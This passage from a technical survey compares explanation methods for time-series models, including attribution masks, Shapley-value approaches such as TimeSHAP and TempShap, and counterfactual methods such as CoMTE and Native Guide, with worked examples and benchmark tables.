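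| Extrmask | – | – | 0.885 | 0.781 |
| Dynamask | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.711 | 0.763 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.918 | 0.454 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.920 | 0.454 |
| LIME | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.932 | 0.438 |
| FIT | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.421 | 0.549 |

LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around one input. In 2021, Dynamask had by far the highest precision of these methods, but in 2023, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and LIME all had precision about 0.2 higher than Dynamask's. Extrmask's advantage in 2023 was that it combined high precision with high recall.

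Rescaling may explain some of the reversal. Crabbé and van der Schaar rescale each map so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 1. If a signed map runs from −1 to 1, a cell with no importance gets a score of 0.5, so a large part of the map appears moderately important. Taking absolute values first would avoid this. Averaging over cut-offs also favours methods whose scores are nearly all 0 or 1. A map can rank every cell correctly and still have low recall if most of its scores are small.

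Such near-binary maps can distort other measures. In Leung and colleagues' own State test, Dynamask scored 0.278 for area under the precision–recall curve, ahead of WinIT's 0.260. Dynamask's maps contain many tied values, so they produce only a few points on the curve, which the usual calculation joins with straight lines. Without that interpolation, Dynamask's score fell to 0.038, while WinIT's stayed at 0.260.

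ContraLSP, from *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024), also learns its replacements, but it moves them towards series unlike the one it is explaining while keeping them within the range of real data. It does this with contrastive learning, which trains a network to place some examples close together and others far apart. It also learns sparse masks for each series individually, so that the masks of different series don't interfere with one another. Replacing a patient's observations with those of a contrasting patient shows what distinguishes the first patient from that other kind of patient, which is narrower than what replacements designed to be uninformative show.

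### TimeX and TimeX++: explainers trained on a whole dataset

Fitting a new mask for every patient is slow. TimeX, by Queen and colleagues, trains a separate explanation network once, which can then produce a mask for any new series. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, develop this approach into TimeX++. The same framework can also generate counterfactuals, altered series that change the prediction. To produce an attribution map, it works as follows:

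1. A transformer computes the probability that each input cell belongs in the explanation, and the method draws a mask of zeros and ones from these probabilities.
2. It keeps the selected cells and fills the others with background values drawn from the dataset.
3. A generator smooths the result into a series that resembles real data.
4. The classifier processes this series, and training penalises any difference from its original prediction.

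Further penalties keep the generated series close to the filled-in one, discourage jumps in the probabilities over time, and keep each probability near a preset value r. Zheng and colleagues describe the last penalty as a way to keep the explanation small, but for attribution they set r to 0.5. The penalty is then lowest when every cell has an even chance of selection, so it discourages probabilities near 0 or 1 instead of favouring a small mask.

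The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve on two synthetic datasets with several variables and on single-variable heartbeat recordings (ECG).

| Method | SeqComb-MV (4 variables) | LowVar (2 variables) | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeX++ | 0.759 | 0.947 | 0.660 |
| TimeX | 0.688 | 0.867 | 0.472 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.330 | 0.869 | 0.418 |
| Dynamask | 0.314 | 0.139 | 0.328 |
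| WinIT | 0.281 | 0.167 | 0.305 |

TimeX++ leads on all three, but the classifier was a transformer, so these results may not carry over to a GRU or a TCN. Dynamask and WinIT both fell behind Integrated Gradients, which they had beaten in their own papers. WinIT may have fallen behind partly because it tracks how predictions change from step to step, whereas these classifiers assign one label to the whole series. Dynamask's very low score on LowVar may be due to its blur, which hardly changes a stretch with little variation.

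Zheng and colleagues also tested the methods on real data by removing the 10% of cells that each ranked highest. The lower the model's performance afterwards, the better the method. On the simulated boilers, Dynamask barely beat random scores when the removed cells were replaced with averages (0.808 against 0.814), but clearly beat them when the replacements were zeros (0.555 against 0.895). TimeX++ did well with both, at 0.385 and 0.361. However, Jang and colleagues found that Extrmask, ContraLSP and TimeX++ all did worse than plain Integrated Gradients in a cumulative removal test on hospital data.

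### Costs and built-in assumptions

FIT took 353 seconds to score 200 MIMIC-III patients, compared with 190 for augmented occlusion, 126 for Integrated Gradients and 5 for DeepLIFT. WinIT's running time grows in proportion to its window. With the settings Leung and colleagues used, a window of 10 steps and three draws per replacement, scoring the 48-hour table with 17 variables takes about 22,000 runs of the network. The analyst also has to train the generators first, and a generator that has learned little about rare conditions will produce poor replacements for patients who have them.

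Dynamask needs no generator but solves a new optimisation problem for each series. This took 3.6 seconds per patient on MIMIC-III, where the researchers fixed a in advance, and 50 seconds per series on the State data, where they tried 11 values. The choice of blur also affects the result. Masks fitted to the same State series with different blurs agreed on only 80% to 85% of cells. TimeX++ is quick to apply once trained, but its maps depend on how well the explanation network generalises to new patients.

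Penalties on jumps make maps easier to read by favouring long, continuous stretches. Dynamask's penalty adds λ_c for each jump up or down, so a single block adds 2λ_c whether it lasts three hours or ten, while three separate one-hour marks add 6λ_c. If a network relies on blood tests at hours 5, 20 and 35, the penalty disfavours the correct map, so a smooth map is not evidence that the network uses long stretches. Crabbé and van der Schaar used the penalty for the State data but not for MIMIC-III. The TimeX++ objective includes a similar penalty by default.

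None of these methods shows the direction of an effect. A mask value indicates only how much of a cell to keep. FIT and WinIT can produce negative scores, but a negative FIT score means the measurement alone would have moved the prediction further from its final value. This can happen whether the risk rose or fell. To find out whether a marked blood-pressure reading raised or lowered the risk, the analyst has to replace it and compare the two predictions.

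## Shapley values for sequences and forecast horizons

The Shapley value of an input is its average contribution to the output over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. For a network, the inputs are the players and the output is the winnings. The sign of a Shapley value shows whether a measurement raised or lowered the output. Shapley values also credit measurements that duplicate each other, which occlusion can miss.

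### A game with three measurements

Suppose a network estimates a patient's risk of death from heart rate, systolic blood pressure and mean blood pressure. The estimate is 10% when all three are set to average values. Using the patient's true heart rate adds 10 percentage points. Using either true blood-pressure reading adds 30 points, but adding the second has no effect because it carries the same information. The estimate is therefore 50% with all three true readings.

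| Order of arrival | Heart rate adds | Systolic adds | Mean adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| heart rate, systolic, mean | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| heart rate, mean, systolic | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| systolic, heart rate, mean | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| systolic, mean, heart rate | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| mean, heart rate, systolic | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| mean, systolic, heart rate | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **10** | **15** | **15** |

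Replacing only the systolic reading or only the mean leaves the risk at 50%, so occlusion gives each a score of zero. Their Shapley values are 15 points each, and the three values add up to the full rise of 40 points.

In general, let P be the set of players. A *coalition* S is a group of players whose true values the network receives, and the *payoff* v(S) is the resulting output. The Shapley value of player i is

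φ_i = Σ [|S|! (|P| − |S| − 1)! / |P|!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all coalitions S that don't contain i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

*ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) lists four properties that together uniquely determine Shapley values. The values add up to the total payoff, players with equal contributions get equal values, a player that never changes the payoff gets zero, and the values for the sum of two games are the sums of the values for each. These properties don't specify what replaces a missing measurement, what counts as a player or what the payoff is, so two analysts can make different choices and get different maps that both show correct Shapley values.

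### Who the players are

A forecaster that receives 24 time steps of 14 variables has 336 input cells and therefore 2³³⁶ (about 10¹⁰¹) coalitions. No computer can run a network that many times, so researchers sample coalitions or reduce the number of players, and usually do both.

The usual sampling method is KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. It runs the network on random coalitions and fits a linear model to the outputs, g(z) = w₀ + Σ w_i z_i, where z_i is 1 if player i keeps its true value and 0 otherwise. With m players, a coalition of size s gets the weight (m − 1) / [C(m,s) · s · (m − s)], where C(m,s) is the number of coalitions of that size. With this weighting, the fitted w_i approach the Shapley values as the sample grows.

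Reducing the number of players makes the scores coarser. The table shows the options for the hospital data, with 48 hours and 17 variables.

| Each player is | Players | Coalitions | What the scores can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| a variable | 17 | 131,072 | when it mattered |
| a time step | 48 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | which variable mattered |
| a six-hour window of one variable | 136 | 9 × 10⁴⁰ | which hour in the window mattered |
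| a group of variables over a segment of time (say 4 groups, 5 segments each) | 20 | 1,048,576 | which variable or hour in the block mattered |
| an input cell | 816 | 4 × 10²⁴⁵ | – |

The choice of players also changes how much credit each variable gets. Suppose a network raises an alarm only if blood pressure is low at both hours 29 and 30 and heart rate is high at hour 30. With cells as players, each of the three readings gets a third of the credit, so blood pressure gets two thirds in total. With variables as players, blood pressure and heart rate get half each. The sum of a variable's cell scores therefore may not equal the score it gets as a single player.

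For this reason, Franco de la Peña and colleagues form the groups before computing the values. Their method can treat each time step, sensor or industrial process as a player. They used it to explain an LSTM that detects attacks on a water-treatment plant, where an operator needs to know which part to inspect.

### TimeSHAP and the forgetting of old events

Early uses of SHAP on recurrent networks often kept the hidden state fixed and altered only the latest row of measurements, so the past could receive no credit. TimeSHAP, which Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) developed at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, alters the whole sequence instead. It needs only the network's outputs and works as follows:

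1. It sets up a baseline table that holds each variable's training average at every step.
2. It splits the sequence into an old part and a recent part, treats them as two players and computes their exact Shapley values from four runs. The split starts just before the latest event and moves back one event at a time.
3. When the old part's value falls below a tolerance η, it merges all the events in that part into a single player.
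4. It computes a value for each remaining event with KernelSHAP, and a separate set of values for the variables.
5. For cell scores, it selects the events and variables whose values exceed a second threshold. Each cell where a selected event and a selected variable meet becomes a player, and the other cells form a few larger groups.

Suppose the fraud score is 0.05 with all events replaced, 0.07 with only the old events kept, 0.80 with only the recent ones kept and 0.82 with both kept. The old events add 0.02 whether they are added first or second, so their Shapley value is 0.02. Because this is below the threshold η = 0.025, TimeSHAP merges them into a single feature.

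Step 3 can merge hundreds of events from the distant past into a single player once the recurrent network's gates have discarded the information from them.

Step 5 reduces the number of players even more. In a table of 60 events and 10 variables, selecting two events and three variables leaves 13 players instead of 600.

*WindowSHAP* (Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues, 2022) criticises TimeSHAP for assuming that the earliest steps matter least. This is only partly fair, because TimeSHAP checks the value of the old part of the sequence before merging it. If an early event matters, TimeSHAP merges fewer steps or none, and still needs a lot of computation. A more serious problem is that it checks the old part's total value. If one old event raised the score by 0.2 and another lowered it by 0.2, the total would be close to zero, and TimeSHAP would hide both effects.

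### The fraud-detection study

Bento and colleagues applied TimeSHAP to a GRU that detects when a criminal has taken over a bank account. The data consisted of about 20 million transactions, logins and *enrolments* (changes such as a new password or device). On the test set, the network caught 79.9% of the fraud while wrongly flagging 0.89% of legitimate cases.

They measured the effect of merging on 1,000 sequences that the network had flagged. With up to 32,000 coalitions per explanation, they could compute exact Shapley values for sequences of about 15 events or fewer.

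| | No merging | η = 0.01 | η = 0.025 | η = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean number of events to score | 182.1 | 50.0 | 32.9 | 19.7 |
| Median number | 138.5 | 23 | 14 | 9 |
| Sequences short enough for exact values | 10.0% | 36.5% | 58.3% | 78.8% |
| Spread between repeated runs (standard deviation ÷ mean) | 1.71 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

The TimeSHAP abstract's figure of 10% of the original length matches the median. At the chosen tolerance of 0.025, an average of 18% of the events remained. The scores at that tolerance still varied between runs by about as much as their average size, so a single explanation of a long sequence needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

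On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score and earlier events for the other 59%. In one sequence of 286 events, the current transaction contributed 0.001 to a score of 0.84, while an enrolment four events earlier contributed 0.48. Fraud analysts recognise the pattern of an enrolment followed by a login and several transactions as a typical takeover.

The client's age was among the most influential variables, and a later audit found a disparity in false alarms for older clients, so the explanations were useful in pointing to a real problem. However, the study didn't compare TimeSHAP with other methods or use a planted signal, so the evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model is mostly that they made sense to experts.

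TimeSHAP explains one output at a time. For networks that update their prediction at every step, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) repeats the procedure for each intermediate prediction, using only the steps up to that point.

### Windows, groups and segments

WindowSHAP treats each window of consecutive time steps in one variable as a player. The *stationary* version uses windows of equal length. The *sliding* version moves one window along the series and, at each position, compares the time steps inside the window with those outside it. The *dynamic* version starts with one window covering each variable's whole series and halves any window whose Shapley value exceeds a threshold.

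Nayebi and colleagues tested all three versions of WindowSHAP on recurrent networks with GRU or GRU-D units, using two brain-injury datasets and MIMIC-III. On 120-hour series, merging ten steps at a time cut computing time by 80%. In deletion tests on 50 cases per dataset, WindowSHAP usually matched or outperformed KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP.

Like TimeSHAP's merging, the dynamic version can miss effects that cancel out. If a variable raised the risk early in the stay and lowered it later, its total may be near zero, and then the method never splits its window. As printed, the rule also never splits a window with a large negative value.

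*GroupSegment-SHAP* (Kim and Park, 2026) groups variables as well as time steps. It clusters variables by how strongly they depend on each other in the training data. For each group, it then cuts the explained series at times when the distribution of values changes. Each player is one group over one segment. In Kim and Park's synthetic tests, the method's overlap with the planted regions was 24.4% higher than the best competitor's.

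GroupSegment-SHAP did much worse in a test by Zhao and colleagues, who planted signals in two of eight variables at different times. It did not rank those two variables highest. With time steps numbered from 0 (oldest) to 23 (latest), it centred their importance at 13.0 and 11.5, when the true centres were 9 and 17. A flat profile has its centre at 11.5. The test suited the method poorly because the variables came in correlated blocks and their distribution never changed over time, so the segmentation had no changes to detect. However, analysts seldom know in advance whether real data will suit the method.

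Elaborate segmentation methods may not be worth the effort. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, compared eight ways of segmenting a series with four classifiers, including a convolutional ResNet. The number of segments mattered more than the segmentation method, and equal-length segments usually did at least as well as those from more elaborate methods.

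Their results also improved when they divided each segment's value by its length, as WindowSHAP already does. Without this step, every hour in a ten-hour segment worth 0.3 ranks above every hour in a two-hour segment worth 0.2, even though the longer segment averages 0.03 per hour and the shorter one 0.10.

### Which lag mattered for which horizon

In forecasting, different inputs may matter for different horizons. Yesterday's temperature might determine the forecast for the next hour, while the temperature at the same time of day might matter more for hour 24. An explanation therefore needs a score for each combination of variable, lag and horizon.

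The simplest approach is to change one reading slightly and record how the forecast changes at each horizon. PAX-TS (Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou, 2025) raises and lowers each reading by 1%, 5% and 10%, and makes smaller changes to the readings up to two steps away so that the series stays smooth. It then divides the change in the forecast by the size of the change in the input, which gives a result close to a gradient without access to the network's internals. The small changes keep the series realistic, but the method can't change a reading of zero because it scales each reading by a percentage.

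They tested it on seven forecasters and ten datasets, with 20 input steps and 20 horizons. SegRNN was the only recurrent network. On seven datasets, SegRNN's forecasts at all horizons responded mainly to the last input step. For monthly rainfall, a transformer's map showed diagonal stripes 12 months apart, which match the yearly cycle. SegRNN's map showed only the last month, and its mean absolute error was 0.80, compared with 0.37 for the transformer.

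The data must account for part of this pattern, along with any bias the recurrent network has towards recent inputs, because nearly all the other forecasters showed the same pattern on three of the seven datasets. Like a gradient, PAX-TS can also overstate the importance of the latest step in a network that adds up many past readings.

### TempShap divides up the forecast error

Zhao and colleagues' TempShap computes Shapley values with single input cells as players. It works as follows:

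1. It replaces every input cell with the variable's training mean and runs the forecaster.
2. It restores the true values one cell at a time in random order and runs the forecaster after each.
3. At each step, it records the change in the payoff at every horizon. The payoff for a coalition S at horizon h is v(S) = −(y(h) − ŷ(h | S))², where y(h) is the value that actually occurred and ŷ(h | S) is the forecast from the partly restored input.
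4. It repeats the process in the reverse order and averages the two results for each cell.
5. It repeats this for more pairs of orders, 32 by default when computing profiles.

With 336 cells, each order takes 337 model runs. Each run returns the forecasts for all horizons, so computing separate Shapley values for each horizon takes no extra runs.

Pairing each random order with its reverse removes much of the randomness. If two cells carry the same information, the first one added gets all the credit. Each comes first once in the pair, so their average scores are equal. With squared error and a linear forecaster, the payoff contains no interactions among more than two cells, so one pair gives exact Shapley values. DLinear is linear, and on weather data from Jena, Germany, the relative error of its Shapley estimates was zero after one pair, compared with 0.67 for two unrelated orders. For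 the LSTM, the errors were 0.22 and 0.60.

The results form a *tensor*, a table with more than two dimensions, with one score for each combination of forecast window, horizon, target, input step and input variable. Averaging the absolute scores over all dimensions except variable and input step shows when each variable mattered. Averaging them over all dimensions except variable and horizon shows how much each variable mattered for near and distant forecasts.

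TempShap's payoff includes the value that actually occurred, so the method explains the forecast's error after the fact, not the forecast itself. Suppose a linear model predicts 15 °C from average inputs. Replacing one average with the true reading adds 6 degrees, and replacing another subtracts 2, so the forecast is 19 °C. The table shows the Shapley values of the two readings.

| Payoff | First reading | Second reading | Total |
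|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast itself | +6 | −2 | +4 |
| Negative squared error, actual temperature 20 °C | +36 | −12 | +24 |
| Negative squared error, actual temperature 13 °C | −48 | +16 | −32 |

The network and inputs are the same in all three rows. The first reading's score is positive if the day turns out warm, because the reading reduced the error, and negative if the day turns out cold. An operator who wants to know today why tomorrow's forecast is high can't compute these scores yet. Zhao and colleagues also tried the forecast itself as the payoff, and the centres of importance moved by at most 0.3 steps, so the timing profiles are similar for both payoffs. The signs, however, have different meanings.

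### TempShap's results

In the first planted test, an LSTM forecast a target that depended on one variable at steps 8 to 11 and another at steps 16 to 19. The centres of these ranges are 9.5 and 17.5. TempShap estimated them as 9.7 and 17.0 and ranked the two variables highest. In a second test, where the variable's influence shrank by 15% with each step of the horizon, the horizon profile followed the same decline.

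Zhao and colleagues then tested duplicated information, using two variables that were equally noisy copies of one hidden signal and six that were pure noise. The *joint value* of the pair is how much the payoff falls when both are missing. Leave-one-out, which is occlusion with the forecast error as its payoff, replaces one cell at a time.

| Correlation between the copies | TempShap's share of the joint value | Leave-one-out's share |
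|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 104% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 109% | 42% |
| 0.20 | 72% | 84% |

With highly correlated copies, leave-one-out misses half of what the pair contributes, because the model can still use one copy when the other is removed. TempShap's shares can exceed 100% because only the total over all cells is fixed. At a correlation of 0.20, the results varied so much between runs that the two methods were indistinguishable. Using whole variables instead of cells as players raised the pair's share to 347%, so the choice of player strongly affects the credit.

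The team also ran deletion tests on three real datasets: the Jena weather data, readings from an electricity transformer (ETTh1) and exchange rates. They ranked the cells on 24 forecast windows, then replaced them with averages in that order on 24 other windows. A higher score means accuracy fell sooner. Scores can exceed 1 because deleting the helpful cells first can leave misleading ones, which make the forecast worse than one from average inputs alone.

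| Data and forecaster | TempShap | TempShap, ignoring signs | PAX-TS | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, LSTM | 1.12 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Weather, transformer | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Weather, DLinear | 1.95 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| ETTh1, LSTM | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| ETTh1, transformer | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| ETTh1, DLinear | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Exchange rates, LSTM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
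| Exchange rates, transformer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Exchange rates, DLinear | 1.82 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Over three training runs of each forecaster, TempShap beat leave-one-out in 26 of 27 comparisons and PAX-TS in 24. The comparison with PAX-TS is uneven because TempShap's ranking uses the actual outcomes and PAX-TS's doesn't. Without the signs, TempShap beat PAX-TS in only 14 of 27. Leave-one-out also uses the outcomes, so it is a fairer comparison, and TempShap's advantage over it is better evidence that sharing credit among duplicates helps.

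This advantage disappeared when the researchers filled in deleted cells with values that a statistical model predicted from the remaining cells (conditional imputation) instead of with averages. TempShap then beat PAX-TS in only 3 of 27 comparisons and leave-one-out in 11. The version that ignores signs had the highest median score. The statistical model fitted ETTh1 poorly, but leaving that dataset out didn't help TempShap, which beat leave-one-out in 5 of the remaining 18 comparisons. TempShap's rankings came from replacing cells with averages, so they may simply suit a test that does the same. Zhao and colleagues leave the cause unresolved.

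The trained forecasters' timing profiles are also less informative than the planted tests might suggest. The table gives the centre of importance, again on a scale from 0 (the oldest step) to 23 (the latest).

| Data | LSTM | Transformer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 12.5 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| ETTh1 | 12.6 | 13.0 | 12.2 |
| Exchange rates | 14.3 | 11.5 | 11.5 |

The LSTM relied most on recent inputs on two datasets and the transformer did on the third, so the order of the architectures is not consistent. Most of the centres are close to 11.5, and Zhao and colleagues describe most of the profiles as nearly uniform. The one clear exception is the centre for the LSTM on exchange rates, which moved back by 3.0 steps when conditional imputation supplied the missing values. Each centre comes from a single trained network. These results are too weak to show that LSTMs have no bias towards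 recent inputs, but they don't support the idea that the bias is strong over 24 steps.

### Learned masks and latent states

Series Saliency, by Pan, Hu and Zhu (2020), fits a mask to each window of data, much as Dynamask does. It looks for the smallest and smoothest region that, when replaced with noise or blur, makes the forecast as inaccurate as possible. Like TempShap, it needs the true future value. Each mask explains the forecast at one horizon, so comparing horizons requires a separate mask for each.

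The smoothness penalty applies between neighbouring variables as well as between time steps, so the map depends on the order of the variables. When the variables have no natural order, Pan and colleagues drop the penalty between them and rearrange them afterwards so that similar ones are next to each other.

They trained a convolutional network, a GRU with attention and LSTNet, which combines convolution with recurrence. But they published maps only for a self-attention network and a linear model that uses the last 50 steps. The linear model serves as a check, because earlier steps can't affect its forecast. Its map highlighted particular variables within the last 50 steps and was uniform before them. The timing is reasonable, but this check doesn't test whether the method finds the right variables.

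NVExplain, by Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) at NVIDIA, doesn't alter the inputs to build its main map. It slides a window along the series and records the network's internal representation Z at each position. It measures how far the representation moves at each step, m(τ) = ‖Z(τ+1) − Z(τ)‖, and scores lag j for horizon h as

S(j,h) = Σ m(t − 1 − a) · exp(−a / s_h), summed over a = 0 to j − 1.

A softmax then turns the scores for each horizon into shares that add up to one.

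The horizon enters this formula only through s_h, a number that grows with the horizon to give older inputs more weight in longer forecasts. The movements m are the same for every horizon. Because the formula fixes in advance how the horizons differ, the map can't show that a network uses yesterday's readings for one horizon and last week's for another. The formula also doesn't separate variables. If j counts steps into the past, the formula always gives an older lag at least as much weight as a newer one. The published map for weather data concentrates on recent lags, so the software probably computes something slightly different.

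Li and colleagues tested NVExplain on MOMENT, a pretrained transformer. They replaced the top-ranked lags with averages and counted the horizons at which the forecast changed much more than in control deletions. On weather data, this happened at 96.3% of horizons for NVExplain, 64.8% for TimeSHAP and 48.5% for Integrated Gradients. On influenza data, Integrated Gradients did better than NVExplain, at 76.1% to 67.1%. The comparison did not include a ranking that simply puts the newest lags first, so it is hard to know whether the internal representations added anything on the weather data.

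A network can be designed to provide exact Shapley values for its own forecasts. SHAPformer, by Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), is a transformer trained to forecast with some groups of inputs missing, so it needs no replacement values. The groups are the seven past days of electricity demand and each additional variable, such as temperature. On real demand data, an explanation took 0.6 seconds, compared with 484 seconds for a standard SHAP method on an ordinary transformer, and the forecast error was about 1% higher. The method works by blocking attention to the missing inputs, so it doesn't carry over to an LSTM or a TCN.

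| Method | What it explains | Recurrent or convolutional networks with published explanations |
|---|---|---|
| TimeSHAP | a classifier's score | GRU |
| WindowSHAP | a classifier's score | GRU, GRU-D |
| TempShap | forecast error, by lag and horizon | LSTM |
| PAX-TS | the forecast, by lag and horizon | SegRNN |
| Series Saliency | forecast error at one horizon | none |
| NVExplain | movement of the internal representation | none |
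| SHAPformer | the forecast, by input group and horizon | none |

None of these studies explained a dilated causal TCN, although TimeSHAP, WindowSHAP, TempShap and PAX-TS need only a model's outputs and would work on one unchanged. The TCN's fixed receptive field would also make the calculation easier. In the earlier intensive-care example, where the receptive field is 29 steps, the analyst can leave out hours 1 to 19, which reduces the number of players from 816 to 493 without changing the remaining players' Shapley values.

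## Finding the smallest change that alters the prediction

A *counterfactual explanation* shows how different the inputs would have to be for the network to predict something else, whereas Shapley values divide an output among the inputs. It is an altered series, close to the original, that the network assigns to another class or whose forecast falls inside a chosen range. If the network predicts that a patient will die, the counterfactual might be the same 48-hour table with higher blood pressure from hour 30 onwards, for which the network predicts survival.

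### Four conflicting aims

Most methods minimise some version of

λ₁ · miss(f(x′), target) + λ₂ · distance(x, x′) + λ₃ · (number of changed cells) + λ₄ · implausibility(x′),

where x is the original series and x′ the altered one. The terms measure *validity* (whether the output reaches the target), *proximity*, *sparsity* and *plausibility*. Wachter and colleagues popularised the first two in 2017, and Schlegel and Seidl (2026), in *What-If Explanations Over Time*, describe the others as common additions.

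Suppose a network raises an alarm when blood pressure averages less than 65 over ten hours, and a patient's average is 60. To stop the alarm, the ten hourly readings must rise by at least 50 in total.

| Edit | Cells changed | Sum of changes | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise every reading by 5 | 10 | 50 | 250 |
| Raise one reading by 50 | 1 | 50 | 2,500 |

Both edits have the same sum of changes. The first has the smaller squared distance from the original series, and the second changes fewer values. However, the second is unrealistic because blood pressure doesn't jump from 60 to 110 for a single hour. Both edits leave the average exactly at the threshold, so moving it safely past the threshold would take a larger change.

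Sparsity is also a poor aim when the network responds to properties of the whole series, such as scale or periodicity. *ConceptCF* (2026) notes that a few points can't capture these properties, so its method edits components of the series instead.

### Swapping whole variables

CoMTE, which Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, builds the altered series from real measurements:

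1. It finds the training examples nearest to the original among those that the classifier correctly assigns to the target class. Each is called a *distractor*.
2. For one distractor, it tries replacing each variable's entire series with the distractor's, and keeps the swap that raises the target class's probability most.
3. It continues with the remaining variables until the probability reaches a threshold, 0.95 in the experiments.
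4. It repeats this for the other distractors and returns the result with the lowest loss.

In its basic form, the loss is (1 − p)² + λn, where p is the probability of the target class and n is the number of swapped variables. Suppose a network gives a patient a 20% chance of survival, and the distractor is a similar patient who survived.

| Series taken from the survivor | Predicted chance of survival |
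|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Heart rate | 0.35 |
| Glucose | 0.22 |
| Blood pressure | 0.62 |
| Blood pressure and heart rate | 0.96 |

Swapping blood pressure alone changes the predicted class. With a penalty weight of λ = 0.2, that swap has a loss of 0.34, compared with 0.40 for swapping heart rate too, so the explanation includes only blood pressure. With λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.24 and 0.20, so the explanation includes both variables. The number of variables in the explanation therefore depends on λ, which the analyst chooses.

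The one-variable explanation shows that this change in blood pressure alone is enough to alter the prediction. It doesn't list every input the network used, since swapping heart rate also raised the predicted chance of survival. It also doesn't show which of the 48 hours mattered.

Finding the smallest set of swaps is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly, and the greedy search can miss the smallest set. In the earlier Shapley example, the risk was 50%, and two blood-pressure readings carried the same information. Suppose the target is a risk below 25% and the distractor's values are average. Swapping both pressures would lower the risk to 20%, but neither swap helps by itself, so the search swaps heart rate first and ends up swapping all three.

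Ates and colleagues tested CoMTE on three sets of supercomputer monitoring data, with 563 to 839 variables per sample, and on arm movement data with 24 variables. Most explanations contained fewer than three variables, though some needed up to ten. For a program with a memory leak, CoMTE swapped two variables, while SHAP returned 187 features. One of the two swapped variables counted successful allocations of very large memory pages, which a leak doesn't necessarily cause, so the researchers suspected a bias in their training data.

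To check faithfulness, Ates and colleagues trained logistic regressions that used only five to nine variables. CoMTE's explanations never included an unused variable, which is nearly guaranteed because swapping one can't raise the probability. The explanations omitted some variables the classifier used. Ates and colleagues say these variables had no effect on the particular decision, but a search for a small sufficient change would also leave out some influential ones.

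In a separate test on misclassified samples, the swaps that corrected one error also corrected over 40% of similar errors on average. None of the classifiers was an LSTM or a TCN.

Using real measurements makes each variable realistic on its own, but it does not guarantee a realistic combination, as Ates and colleagues argue it does. For example, if CoMTE swaps systolic pressure and leaves mean pressure unchanged, the resulting pair of readings may be physically impossible.

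### Copying a segment from a neighbour

Native Guide changes a stretch of time instead of a whole variable. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020), in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, describe these steps:

1. Find the *nearest unlike neighbour*, the closest training series in another class.
2. Use a class activation map to find the short segment that matters most to the classification.
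3. Copy the neighbour's values for that segment into the original series.
4. If the class doesn't change, lengthen the segment and try again.

The search always succeeds, because in the worst case the segment grows to cover the whole series and the result is the neighbour itself. The map only determines where the search starts. In a causal TCN, the map's peak can lag behind the event, so the first segments may miss the event and the final segment may be longer than necessary.

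Delaney and colleagues tested Native Guide on a convolutional network with five single-variable datasets. They compared it with Wachter's two-term objective, which often changed scattered points and produced erratic spikes. They used four outlier detectors to check whether the altered series were off-distribution. The detectors flagged a smaller share of Native Guide's series in 18 of 20 comparisons, with one tie. On heartbeat recordings, they flagged 2% to 26% of Native Guide's series and 22% to 50% of those from Wachter's objective, so measured realism depends heavily on the choice of detector.

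A copied segment can still leave a sudden jump where it meets the original values. Starting from a different neighbour also gives a different counterfactual for the same series, and both can be valid.

### Why abrupt edits can exploit the network

A spike can change a prediction for reasons unrelated to what the network learned about patients. Suppose a TCN's first layer has a filter with weights 1, −2 and 1, which returns zero whenever readings rise or fall steadily. Raising one reading by 50 adds 50, −100 and 50 to the filter's successive outputs. If real series rarely push those outputs beyond 10, training has hardly constrained how later layers respond to −100. In an LSTM, one extreme reading can close the forget gate and erase the cell's memory.

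Zheng and colleagues compare such edits to adversarial noise, meaning small meaningless changes that flip a classifier's output. The counterfactual version of TimeX++ tries to prevent them by restricting where edits can fall. One network selects a mask M of cells, another computes the edits E, and the altered series is

x′ = x + M ⊙ E.

The training objective rewards reaching the target class and includes penalties similar to those used for attribution. But the preset selection probability is 0.1 instead of 0.5, so the penalty favours a small mask, unlike in attribution.

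The tests covered an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN). The table gives results for the synthetic SeqComb-MV dataset. Validity is the share of altered series that reached the target class. Sparsity is the share of cells changed, and proximity is the average absolute change over all cells. Lower is better for both. CONFETTI searches for subsequences to replace, and M-CELS uses saliency to guide its edits.

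| Method | LSTM: validity | Sparsity | Proximity | CNN: validity | Sparsity | Proximity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoMTE | 99% | 43% | 0.078 | 100% | 45% | 0.085 |
| CONFETTI | 91% | 24% | 0.036 | 100% | 30% | 0.051 |
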